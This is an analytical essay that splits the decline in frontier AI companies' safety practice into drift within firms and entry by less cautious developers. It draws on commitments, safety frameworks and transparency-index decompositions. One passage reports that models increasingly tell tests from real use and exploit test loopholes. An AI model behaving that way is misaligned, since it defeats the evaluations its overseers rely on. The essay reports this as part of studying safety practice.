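# Within-firm drift and the entry of less cautious developers: two sources of decline in frontier AI safety practice

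## Two ways an industry's safety practice can decline

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2022 there were few such companies, and the best known were OpenAI, Anthropic and the Google laboratories that later merged into Google DeepMind. By 2026 others had reached or come close to the frontier, including xAI (founded by Elon Musk), the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Mistral in France. Over the same years, critics have accused the industry of growing careless about the dangers of what it builds.

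An industry's safety practice can decline in two ways. The companies already in it can do less safety work than they used to, or companies that never did much can join them. Either change lowers the average amount of safety work per company, so nobody can tell from the average alone which one happened.

### Safety practice and the promises about it

Safety practice means what a developer does to find and limit dangers from its models, including testing, safeguards, security against theft, disclosure, and the authority to stop a release. A developer might begin by working out how a criminal could use a new model, then pay specialists to attack it (red-teaming), release it to a small group first, and publish the test results in a system card. Outsiders can read the system card but seldom see the testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with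 contributions from more than 100 experts, found that missing incident reports and weak monitoring make it hard to judge how consistently developers do any of this.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The core of the policy is usually an "if-then" commitment. For example, if a model gives novices real help in making a biological weapon, the developer will add tighter security, limits on access and live monitoring. The promised response differs a good deal from firm to firm. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI committed to halting development of a model at its "Critical" level until specified safeguards were in place, while Nvidia, at its highest risk score, required a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee. Developers also rewrite these documents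 often. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from September 2023 to 2026, in *Published company policies*. Changes in the text may not match changes in practice, because a framework is only a promise. A company could tighten its framework while cutting its testers' hours, or weaken it without changing how it tests.

The first big round of promises came on 21 July 2023, before most of these frameworks existed, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) groups eight promises under safety, security and trust. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks. They would protect unreleased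 model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would label AI-made content, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, study the harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer prevention. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July text covered only models more powerful than any the industry had yet released. A company still catching up could have signed it without taking on any obligations for its next model. The September text closed this gap by comparing each new model with the signatory's own best one. Neither text included penalties or monitoring. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what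 the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, meaning the researchers found no public evidence of it, though a company may well keep such measures private. Earlier signatories tended to score higher. That fits the idea that an average depends on who has joined the group, but the later signatories included firms like Adobe and Salesforce, whose business is quite different from OpenAI's.

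Many of the frameworks came from the second round. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, to explain how it will stay below them, and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies may change their approach if they explain why publicly. A company can therefore revise its framework without breaching the commitments, but revising it without a public explanation is hard to reconcile with them.

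The effect of the Seoul commitments depends on which companies signed them as well as on what they promised. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names xAI, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu among the 16 signatories, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. A few more companies had joined by February 2025. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, without a published framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers made separate pledges through a national industry alliance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them.

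### Drift inside a firm

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how an organisation becomes less safe without anyone deciding that it should. It pictures all the ways of doing a job as a space with three edges, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by seeking efficiency, and staff push away from overload by seeking less effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety edge.

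The movement happens in small steps. People vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas, and they keep the variations that save money or trouble. Over time, he wrote, the work "very likely" migrates to the boundary.

One reason nobody stops short of the safety boundary is that nobody knows exactly where it is. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a plain-language account of the model, explains that this is why Rasmussen's diagram has two safety lines, one for the real boundary and one for where people believe it to be. The other reason is that engineers protect dangerous systems with several defences, so that one can fail without disaster. When one lapses, the others hold, nothing visible happens and the lapse becomes routine. How far one department can safely go then depends on which defences other departments have already let lapse,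 which it usually cannot see. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

The ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987 was one of Rasmussen's cases. The people responsible for the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew had each economized in sensible ways at different times, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. In Rasmussen's reading, the conditions for such an accident are already in place, and if the final slip had not set it off, another would have. Court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl suggested the same pattern.

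AI developers also layer their defences. Bengio and colleagues describe a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, with filters on its inputs and outputs and a monitor over the whole system. Suppose a developer normally gives outside testers four weeks with a new model. One launch runs late, so the testers get two weeks, and the filters happen to stop the attacks they would have found with more time. Because nothing goes wrong, the developer makes two weeks its normal testing period.

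Rasmussen's evidence came from ferries and chemical plants, so applying his model to AI companies is an analogy, and it fits some of their practices better than others. It fits shortened testing well, but less so a management decision to strike out a written promise, because that change is deliberate. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, gives examples of weakening that a developer announced and explained, and of weakening that no changelog mentioned. All of these count as within-firm drift, which means a decline over time in the same developer's safety practice, whether or not anyone intended it.

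Rasmussen was sceptical of widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use up the extra room, and of safety campaigns, because they counter cost pressure only while someone keeps them going. He thought it more promising to find the boundary and make it visible to the people working near it.

The model describes what happens to the defences of an organisation already in operation, so it has little to offer on a company that enters the industry with hardly any. Rasmussen mentioned new installations mainly to observe that industry had developed predictive risk analysis to get new plants accepted, and had done less to apply it to plants already running. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show that its risk is acceptable before the plant can run. The White House and Seoul commitments set no such requirement for new developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the frontier or came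 near it without signing either.

### Decline by arrival

A new company can lower an industry's average safety score even if no existing company changes anything. Suppose an industry has three companies that each score 60 out of 100 for safety practice, and a fourth enters with a score of 20. The average falls from 60 to 50. It would also fall to 50 if no company entered and each of the original three slipped from 60 to 50.

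| What happens | Each of the three original firms | Newcomer | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | none | 60 |
| A newcomer arrives and nobody else changes | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| All three loosen and nobody arrives | 50 | none | 50 |
| A newcomer arrives and all three loosen | 50 | 20 | 42.5 |
| A newcomer arrives while all three improve | 70 | 20 | 57.5 |

The entry effect is the change in the average caused by adding a developer with a different score. The exit effect is the change caused by a developer dropping out, and the two together make up the composition effect. The fall in the second row is real, because the public now lives with a fourth model that was built with few precautions. But the three original firms are as careful as they were before, so a headline saying that AI companies had relaxed their standards would be wrong about every one of them.

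The last row is stranger. All three original firms have improved by ten points and the average has still gone down.

The distinction determines whose behaviour has to change. If established developers have loosened their safety practices, the remedy is to hold them to what they promised. If firms with weaker practices have entered the industry, the average can fall even if established developers keep every promise, so the remedy has to reach companies that promised little or nothing.

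### Four answers

There are four accounts of how frontier AI safety practice has changed since 2022. Established firms may have become less cautious, less cautious firms may have entered the industry, the new firms may have caused the established ones to loosen their practices, or practice may have improved on balance.

A single news story can support both of the first two. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios in July 2026, reported on an index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. According to the index, the largest companies had weakened key commitments, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had received failing grades. Within-firm drift and the entry of less cautious developers can happen at the same time, as in the fourth row of the table, and the remaining question is then how much each contributed to the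 decline.

The stronger, causal answer is that established firms loosened their safety practices because less careful firms had entered the industry. This is plausible because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, found that some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Such a clause shows that a company foresaw this situation, but not that it ever acted on the clause. Competitive pressure can also exist without newcomers, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete with one another. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the companies had brought the race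 on themselves by stalling regulation for years. If he is right, the established firms would probably have loosened their practices even if no new firm had entered.

There is a case that safety practice has improved since 2022, when there was little of it. Developers began publishing safety frameworks only in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It is less clear whether the frameworks make anyone safer. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that they had become fuller but said they had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

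So this last answer is compatible with a good deal of loosening. Counting frameworks from 2022 shows progress, even if tracking the wording of a single company's promises from September 2023 shows a retreat.

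## Deciding what to measure and who counts as a new entrant

Before dividing a decline between old firms and new ones, a researcher has to decide what evidence counts as safety practice, which companies make up the industry and from what date, and how much weight to give each one in the average. Each decision has more than one defensible option, and someone who wanted a particular answer could get close to it by choosing among them.

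### Commitments, conduct and outcomes

Written commitments are the easiest evidence to study because they are public and dated, and anyone can compare two versions line by line. But a count of weakened commitments is biased, because it includes drift among established developers and leaves out a newcomer with no safety framework, which has no commitment to weaken. The share of companies with a framework falls when such a newcomer enters, but it doesn't change when an established developer weakens its framework.

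Conduct means what a developer did, such as whether it ran the tests it had planned, gave outsiders access, and published its safety report when it released the model. This is closest to what safety practice means, but much of it is hidden from outsiders. Wang and colleagues had to rely on the White House signatories' own documents, and the two of them who scored every company disagreed on about one judgement in four before the whole team settled the differences. Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those that make neither got full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

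The public ultimately cares about outcomes, such as whether a model helps someone break into a computer or misleads the person using it. But outcomes depend on the model's capabilities as well as its developer's caution. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A weaker model with the same safeguards might have failed, making its developer look more careful.

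The three kinds of evidence can move in different directions in the same year. Bengio and colleagues report that safety commitments expanded in 2025 while reliable testing before release became harder, because models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore keep its promises, run the same tests as the year before and learn less from them. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Their conduct improved, but the danger had also grown, so the public may have been no safer. Conduct can also get worse with no visible outcome, as when a developer halves its testing time and has no accident.

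Drift and entry are both claims about what companies do, so conduct is the right thing to measure when researchers can observe it. When they can't, they can use commitments instead, as long as they don't report a weaker promise as weaker testing. They also need to use the same measure for every company. Judging OpenAI by its broken promises and DeepSeek by how its models behave would not show which company accounts for a decline.

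### When the newcomers arrived

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. From index scores and release dates, one can calculate how far behind the leading model each newcomer's model was at release.

The distance from the frontier can be measured in points or in time, and the two measures can give very different results. In June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was only three points behind the best model, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached the same level almost fifteen months earlier. The best score had risen only slightly in between. Three months later Alibaba's next model matched June's best score but was seven points behind the frontier, because the week before, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, which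 work through a problem at length before answering.

Using both criteria is safer. The table lists each developer's first model that scored within four points of the best score at the time and came within four months of the first rival to reach the same score.

| Developer | Model | Release | Score | Leader that day | Points behind | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1 | 1 month |
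| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 2 | 3½ months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | OpenAI's o1, 142.8 | 3 | 1 month |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.2 | OpenAI's o1, 142.8 | 4 | 2 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | xAI's Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 | 3 months |

These dates are uncertain because the cut-offs are a judgement and the scores have margins of error several points wide. Epoch AI scored the version of Grok 3 that became available to programmers in April 2025, when Google was already six points ahead. A stricter standard would date xAI's arrival to July 2025, when Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3.

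A different index also gives different lags. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days between each open-weight release and the first proprietary model with the same score. By that method Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, which would leave R1 just outside a four-month limit. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. By then GPT-4o was no longer the best model available.

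Which developers count as new entrants depends on whether they have to reach the frontier or only come near it. Epoch AI, using data up to December 2025, found that every model at the very front since 2023 had been American. If the frontier means the single best model, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not entered it by then, and xAI is the only clear newcomer of the five. That definition is too narrow for a study of safety, because a model a few months behind the best can do most of the same damage.

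Developers also fall back. By spring 2025, the newest models from Meta and Mistral were both about 12 points behind the leader. Meta returned to within three points in April 2026 with Muse Spark. Reapplying the four-point rule at every date would make Meta enter the industry, leave it and enter again in under two years. The industry's average would jump each time, even if Meta's safety practice never changed. It makes more sense to keep a developer in the group once it has entered, because people continue to use its models.

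These five are not the whole list. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building leading open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is one of these companies, and unlike DeepSeek it had signed the Seoul commitments. Treating DeepSeek as representative of all Chinese entrants would hide that difference.

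### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta is hard to classify as either an established developer or a new entrant. It has run an AI research laboratory since 2013, longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, and it signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. But the Llama 2 model it released that month was 13 points behind GPT-4, and it published its safety framework only in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. The framework counts as an improvement by an existing firm if Meta is an established developer, but if Meta is treated as a July 2024 entrant, it entered without a framework. Both classifications are defensible, so any calculation should be done under each.

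Whether OpenAI counts as a new entrant depends on when the record starts. In 2022 it was a newcomer compared with Google. Epoch AI's table lists four large language models that Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories, built between December 2021 and April 2022, and it marks all four as unreleased. Google's PaLM, which used the most computing power of the four, took about eight times as much to train as InstructGPT, which OpenAI was already offering to outside programmers in January 2022. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public that November. Google may have held its models back for commercial reasons as much as from caution. Even so, a record that began in 2021 could describe the next two years as the entry of a less cautious developer, OpenAI. If the record starts at the end of 2022, OpenAI is an incumbent, and any loosening it does after that counts as drift.

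Anthropic shows that an entrant can raise the average. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and on Epoch AI's scale it first passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, only five months before Llama 3.1. By measured capability alone, it would be a later entrant. Yet it published its safety framework in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had one. Wang and colleagues gave it 80.0%, against 76.7% for Google and 73.3% for Microsoft, and found that, of the 16 companies, only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats.

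There is a practical case for counting Anthropic as established, since it was already building large language models in 2022 and its promises go back far enough to trace what happened to them. But moving the most careful newcomer into the established group makes the remaining newcomers look worse, so part of any gap between the two groups comes from the classification itself.

### A gap between groups that is not an entry effect

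The White House scores show how easily a difference between early and late joiners can pass for an entry effect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Adding those eight and Apple takes the average from 69% down to about 53%, with no company changing anything. (The scores that the paper lists for the September group average 42.9%, and they fit the printed 44.6% only if Adobe scored 50.0% instead of the 36.7% shown. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings puts the overall mean at 52%.)

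These companies were new to the list of signatories, but most of them were never frontier developers, so this is not evidence of an entry effect, even though it looks like one. Wang and colleagues thought some of the commitments were unsuitable for companies that largely do not develop models. The newcomers that matter here, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, did not sign, so the study doesn't show how their arrival changed the industry.

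Wang and colleagues considered whether the July 2023 signatories scored higher than the September ones because they had more time to publish evidence. They thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suggested instead that the commitments were a better fit for the July group's ordinary business. Inflection signed in July but scored 36.7%, the same as two September signatories, Palantir and Scale AI. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and all of them had joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, by the time of scoring. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7%. Membership raised scores a little, because it was the main way to earn a point for sharing information about risks. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score suggests that the gap has more to do with the kind of company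 than with when it signed.

A fair test of entry would compare developers of similar models at the time each developer enters the field. Scores from a single date don't allow that comparison. They also can't show drift, because they include no earlier score for the same company.

### How much each developer should count

The simplest average weights every company equally. It suits questions about norms, such as whether a typical developer publishes its test results, and it needs no data on market share. But it counts Mistral as much as OpenAI, so the entry of a small laboratory shifts the result as much as the entry of a large one.

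Weighting by use instead measures how much care went into the model that a typical request reaches. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send work to many companies' models. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November 2026 were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. Two DeepSeek models handled about 80 trillion. In August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the top ten models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

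These weights would make DeepSeek's safety practice count for more than that of any American company, which is hard to defend as a picture of the whole market. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use a company's own app or buy access from it directly. Spending on OpenRouter is also divided among models differently from tokens. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending on software implementation, the task that draws the most money, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%.

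Usage weights are also unstable. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast led the platform in the first week of December 2025, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens. Less than a year later, the platform was carrying around forty times as much text and xAI had no model in the top nine. Most of the new traffic came from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their own work each time. Agents sent 79% of tokens by November 2026, up from 19% a year before, so token counts now reflect automated steps more than human use. An average weighted by usage could therefore change a lot within a year even if no developer changed its practices.

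The argument for weighting by capability is that the most serious dangers appear first in the strongest models. On this view a developer eight months behind matters less than the leader, though how far behind the followers are depends on the test:

- Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on Epoch AI's general index.
- Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.
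- On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, stood 93 days behind on the scale Raschka used, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, stood 177 days behind.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind when it tested the model in April 2026.

The estimates differ partly because of which tests the researchers could use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which raises the scores of models that have seen them. For computer security, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag than Epoch AI's general index gives, so someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would give open-weight developers somewhat less weight. All of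 these figures describe publicly released models, and as Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A lag of a few months matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, add a filter when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold, and anyone with the skill can train the refusals out. Usage figures will miss many of those copies because people run them on their own machines. These are reasons to count open-weight models more heavily in a safety average, though nobody has established how much more. On the other side, publication lets independent researchers examine a model directly, although Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the account of its training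 data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Any effect of open weights should be attributed to the model rather than the company. Established developers also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while xAI offered Grok 4 only through its own service. Meta became known for its open Llama models but later did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

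## Calculating how much each source contributes

Economists have a formula for splitting a change in an industry's average between the firms that stayed, the firms that arrived and the firms that left. They developed it for productivity, which is how much a firm produces from its inputs. A country's factories can become more productive because each one improves, or because better factories open and worse ones close. The same formula works with a safety score in place of productivity.

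### The formula

The version that suits safety scores best comes from *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015). Let C be the mean score of the continuing firms, which are present at both dates, E the mean score of the entrants and X the mean score of the firms that exit. The number 1 marks the earlier date and 2 the later one. If every firm counts equally, sE is the entrants' share of all firms at the later date, and sX is the leavers' share of all firms at the earlier date. Then:

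Change in mean = (C2 − C1) + sE × (E2 − C2) + sX × (C1 − X1)

At the later date the industry consists of continuing firms and entrants, so its mean is C2 plus the entrants' effect, sE × (E2 − C2). At the earlier date it consists of continuing firms and firms about to leave, so its mean is C1 + sX × (X1 − C1). Subtracting the earlier mean from the later one gives the formula.

The first term, C2 − C1, is the within-firm effect, the change that would have happened if no firm had entered or left. The second is the entry effect, which is negative when new firms score below the continuing firms at the same date. The third is the exit effect, which is negative when the firms that left had scored above those that stayed.

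In the earlier example, three firms fell from 60 to 50 and a fourth entered with a score of 20. The within-firm effect is −10. The new firm is one of four and scores 30 points below the others, so the entry effect is a quarter of −30, or −7.5. Together, the two effects account for the whole fall in the average from 60 to 42.5.

If some firms count for more than others, the formula needs an extra term. Suppose two firms score 70 and 30 and split the market evenly, so the weighted mean is 50. A year later neither has changed its practice, but the firm scoring 30 has three-quarters of the market and the weighted mean is 40. Melitz and Polanec split the continuing firms' change into the change in their unweighted mean, here zero, and the change in the covariance between market share and score, here −10. The covariance is the gap between a firm's share and the average share, multiplied by the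 gap between its score and the average score, summed over all continuing firms. It falls when customers move towards less careful developers.

Melitz and Polanec calculated that this movement of business between surviving firms accounted for about a quarter of productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000. The calculations below count every AI company equally, so this term drops out, and they cannot show whether users moved towards the less careful companies.

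An older formula, from *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001), compares entrants with the industry average at the earlier date. The two formulas give different results whenever the continuing firms' scores have changed. If three firms slip from 60 to 50 and a newcomer also arrives at 50, the newcomer does not change the average. The older formula still attributes 2.5 of the ten points lost to the newcomer, because 50 is below the earlier average of 60.

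The two formulas can give entry effects of opposite sign. Slovenian labour productivity rose by about 50 log points (each roughly one per cent) between 1995 and 2000. New firms were less productive than surviving firms in every year, so Melitz and Polanec put the effect of entry at −2 points. The older formula put it at +10, because the new firms of 2000 were much more productive than the average firm of 1995.

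For AI companies, another reason to compare newcomers with continuing firms at the same date is that the people who run safety indices keep changing the questions. The 2025 scores of a newcomer and an established developer at least come from the same questionnaire.

Every formula requires a choice of period. Foster and colleagues reported that new plants held about 1% of employment in American manufacturing when researchers compared one year with the next, and 26% when they compared years a decade apart. Over a longer period, more of the industry counts as entrants. If a firm enters and then gets worse, its low score is part of the entry effect over a long period that includes its arrival, but the same fall is within-firm drift over a short period that begins after it.

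### Transparency scores, 2024 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the only public series that scores many AI companies out of 100 over several years. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses about its flagship foundation model (a large model that other products build on), including its training data, computing power, risks, safeguards and users. Two members of the team score every answer separately, and companies can then contest the result. In May 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reported a mean score of 58 for 14 developers. The next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), reported a mean of 41 for 13 developers.

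| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Adept | – | 33 | left |
| Aleph Alpha | – | 75 | left |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | left |
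| Microsoft | – | 62 | left |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | left |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

(One passage by Wan and colleagues gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published mean of 40.69.)

The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from an average of 55.3 to 49.2, a within-firm effect of −6.1. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, almost 28 points below the nine's 2025 average. They made up four of the 13 companies scored that year, so the entry effect is −8.5. The five companies that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, against 55.3 for those that stayed, and their departure lowered the overall average by another 2.6 points. Entry accounts for about half of the total fall of 17.2 points, within-firm change for about a third, and exit for the rest.

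The older formula would give −4.4 for the continuing companies, −11.2 for the newcomers and −1.7 for the leavers, raising the newcomers' share of the decline from half to nearly two-thirds. A third formula, which Griliches and Regev published in 1995, uses the midpoint of the two averages as its reference point and gives −3.9, −8.6 and −4.7. Entry contributes the most under all three formulas.

The within-firm figure hides a wide spread. Seven of the nine continuing companies lost a combined 102 points, while IBM and Writer, neither of which builds frontier models, gained 47. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, makes the continuing companies look much steadier than the frontier developers among them were.

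The same calculation for the previous interval gives a very different result. The mean rose by 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024, and the eight companies scored both times accounted for almost 19 of those points. The six newcomers averaged nearly the same as the eight, so their entry barely changed the mean.

### The frontier developers alone

Most of the companies in the index have little to do with frontier safety. A narrower calculation includes only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta as continuing firms and DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI as newcomers. The continuing firms' average score fell from 51.75 to 38.25, a within-firm effect of −13.5. The newcomers averaged 24, which makes the entry effect −6.1. Within-firm change explains 69% of the fall in this calculation, compared with 35% in the broader one.

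Much of that depends on Meta, which lost 29 of the 54 points that the four developers lost in all. Meta accounts for 37% of the whole decline, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together for 32%, and the newcomers for 31%. The established developers' share is therefore 69% if Meta is counted among them and 32% if it is not.

Meta can also count as an entrant, since it reached the frontier only in July 2024, two months after that year's index. Removing its 2024 score and counting it among the 2025 newcomers gives a within-firm effect of −8.3 and an entry effect of −8.5.

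| Companies compared | Start | Within-firm | Entry | Exit | Total | Within-firm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored | May 2024 | −6.1 | −8.5 | −2.6 | −17.2 | 35% |
| Frontier developers, Meta established | May 2024 | −13.5 | −6.1 | none | −19.6 | 69% |
| Frontier developers, Meta a newcomer | May 2024 | −8.3 | −8.5 | none | −16.9 | 49% |
| Frontier developers, Meta established | October 2023 | −6.3 | −6.1 | none | −12.4 | 51% |
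| Frontier developers, Meta a newcomer | October 2023 | −0.7 | −8.5 | none | −9.2 | 7% |

The starting date affects the result as much as Meta does. From October 2023 to 2025, Anthropic gained ten points, Google gained one and OpenAI lost 13, so their combined score hardly changed. All three scores fell if measured from May 2024.

Neither starting date is clearly right. In 2023 the research team searched for public information itself, and in 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports. Companies used those reports to disclose information they had never published, and Bommasani and colleagues calculated that this added 14.2 points to the average score. A comparison that starts in 2024 therefore starts from an unusually good year. One that starts in 2023 compares what the team could find by searching with what most companies later volunteered, which could hide a real decline.

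Mistral is missing from the table because it fits neither column well. It lost 37 points, the biggest fall in the index. Adding it to the frontier group as a continuing firm raises the within-firm share to 83%. That drift would be real, but it would belong to a later entrant, so it would be little evidence of whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had loosened their safety practices. Part of the fall came from a change of product, because the team scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in 2024 and Medium 3, whose weights Mistral did not publish, in 2025.

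### How changes to the index affect the result

In this calculation, an "entrant" is a company that joined the index, and most entrants had already been building models for some time. Midjourney's flagship in 2025, for example, was the seventh version of its image generator. Bommasani and colleagues had invited xAI to take part in the 2024 edition, but it did not submit a report, and at that time the team scored only companies that did.

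The team changed the rule in 2025, when it also scored six important companies that had not submitted reports. Applying the 2024 rule to the 2025 edition leaves seven companies: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They averaged 54.1, so the mean would have fallen by less than four points instead of 17. There would also have been no entry effect, because none of the four newcomers submitted a report. But a flaw of the 2024 rule is that a secretive company can keep its low score out of the average by declining to submit one.

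The companies that left the index raise the same difficulty. Microsoft declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI did not respond, but neither had shut down, so the exit effect of −2.6 partly measures companies' willingness to submit reports. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, the proportion of invited companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% in a year.

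A company's score depends partly on who writes its report, because the company can reveal private information while an outside researcher can only find what is already public. In 2025 the research team wrote the reports for six companies, which averaged 25, less than half the average of the other seven. All four newcomers were among the six, so some of the entry effect comes from how the team collected evidence.

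Wan and colleagues offer a partial check. Six of the questions concern things that are public by nature, such as whether a company has released its model's weights or published its terms of use. On those six, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points, and companies whose reports the team wrote averaged 3.5. The second group scored about a quarter lower on these questions, compared with about half lower in total. This suggests that the newcomers were less open, but by less than their total scores imply. The evidence is limited because there are only six questions and the second group included Anthropic and Mistral as well as newcomers.

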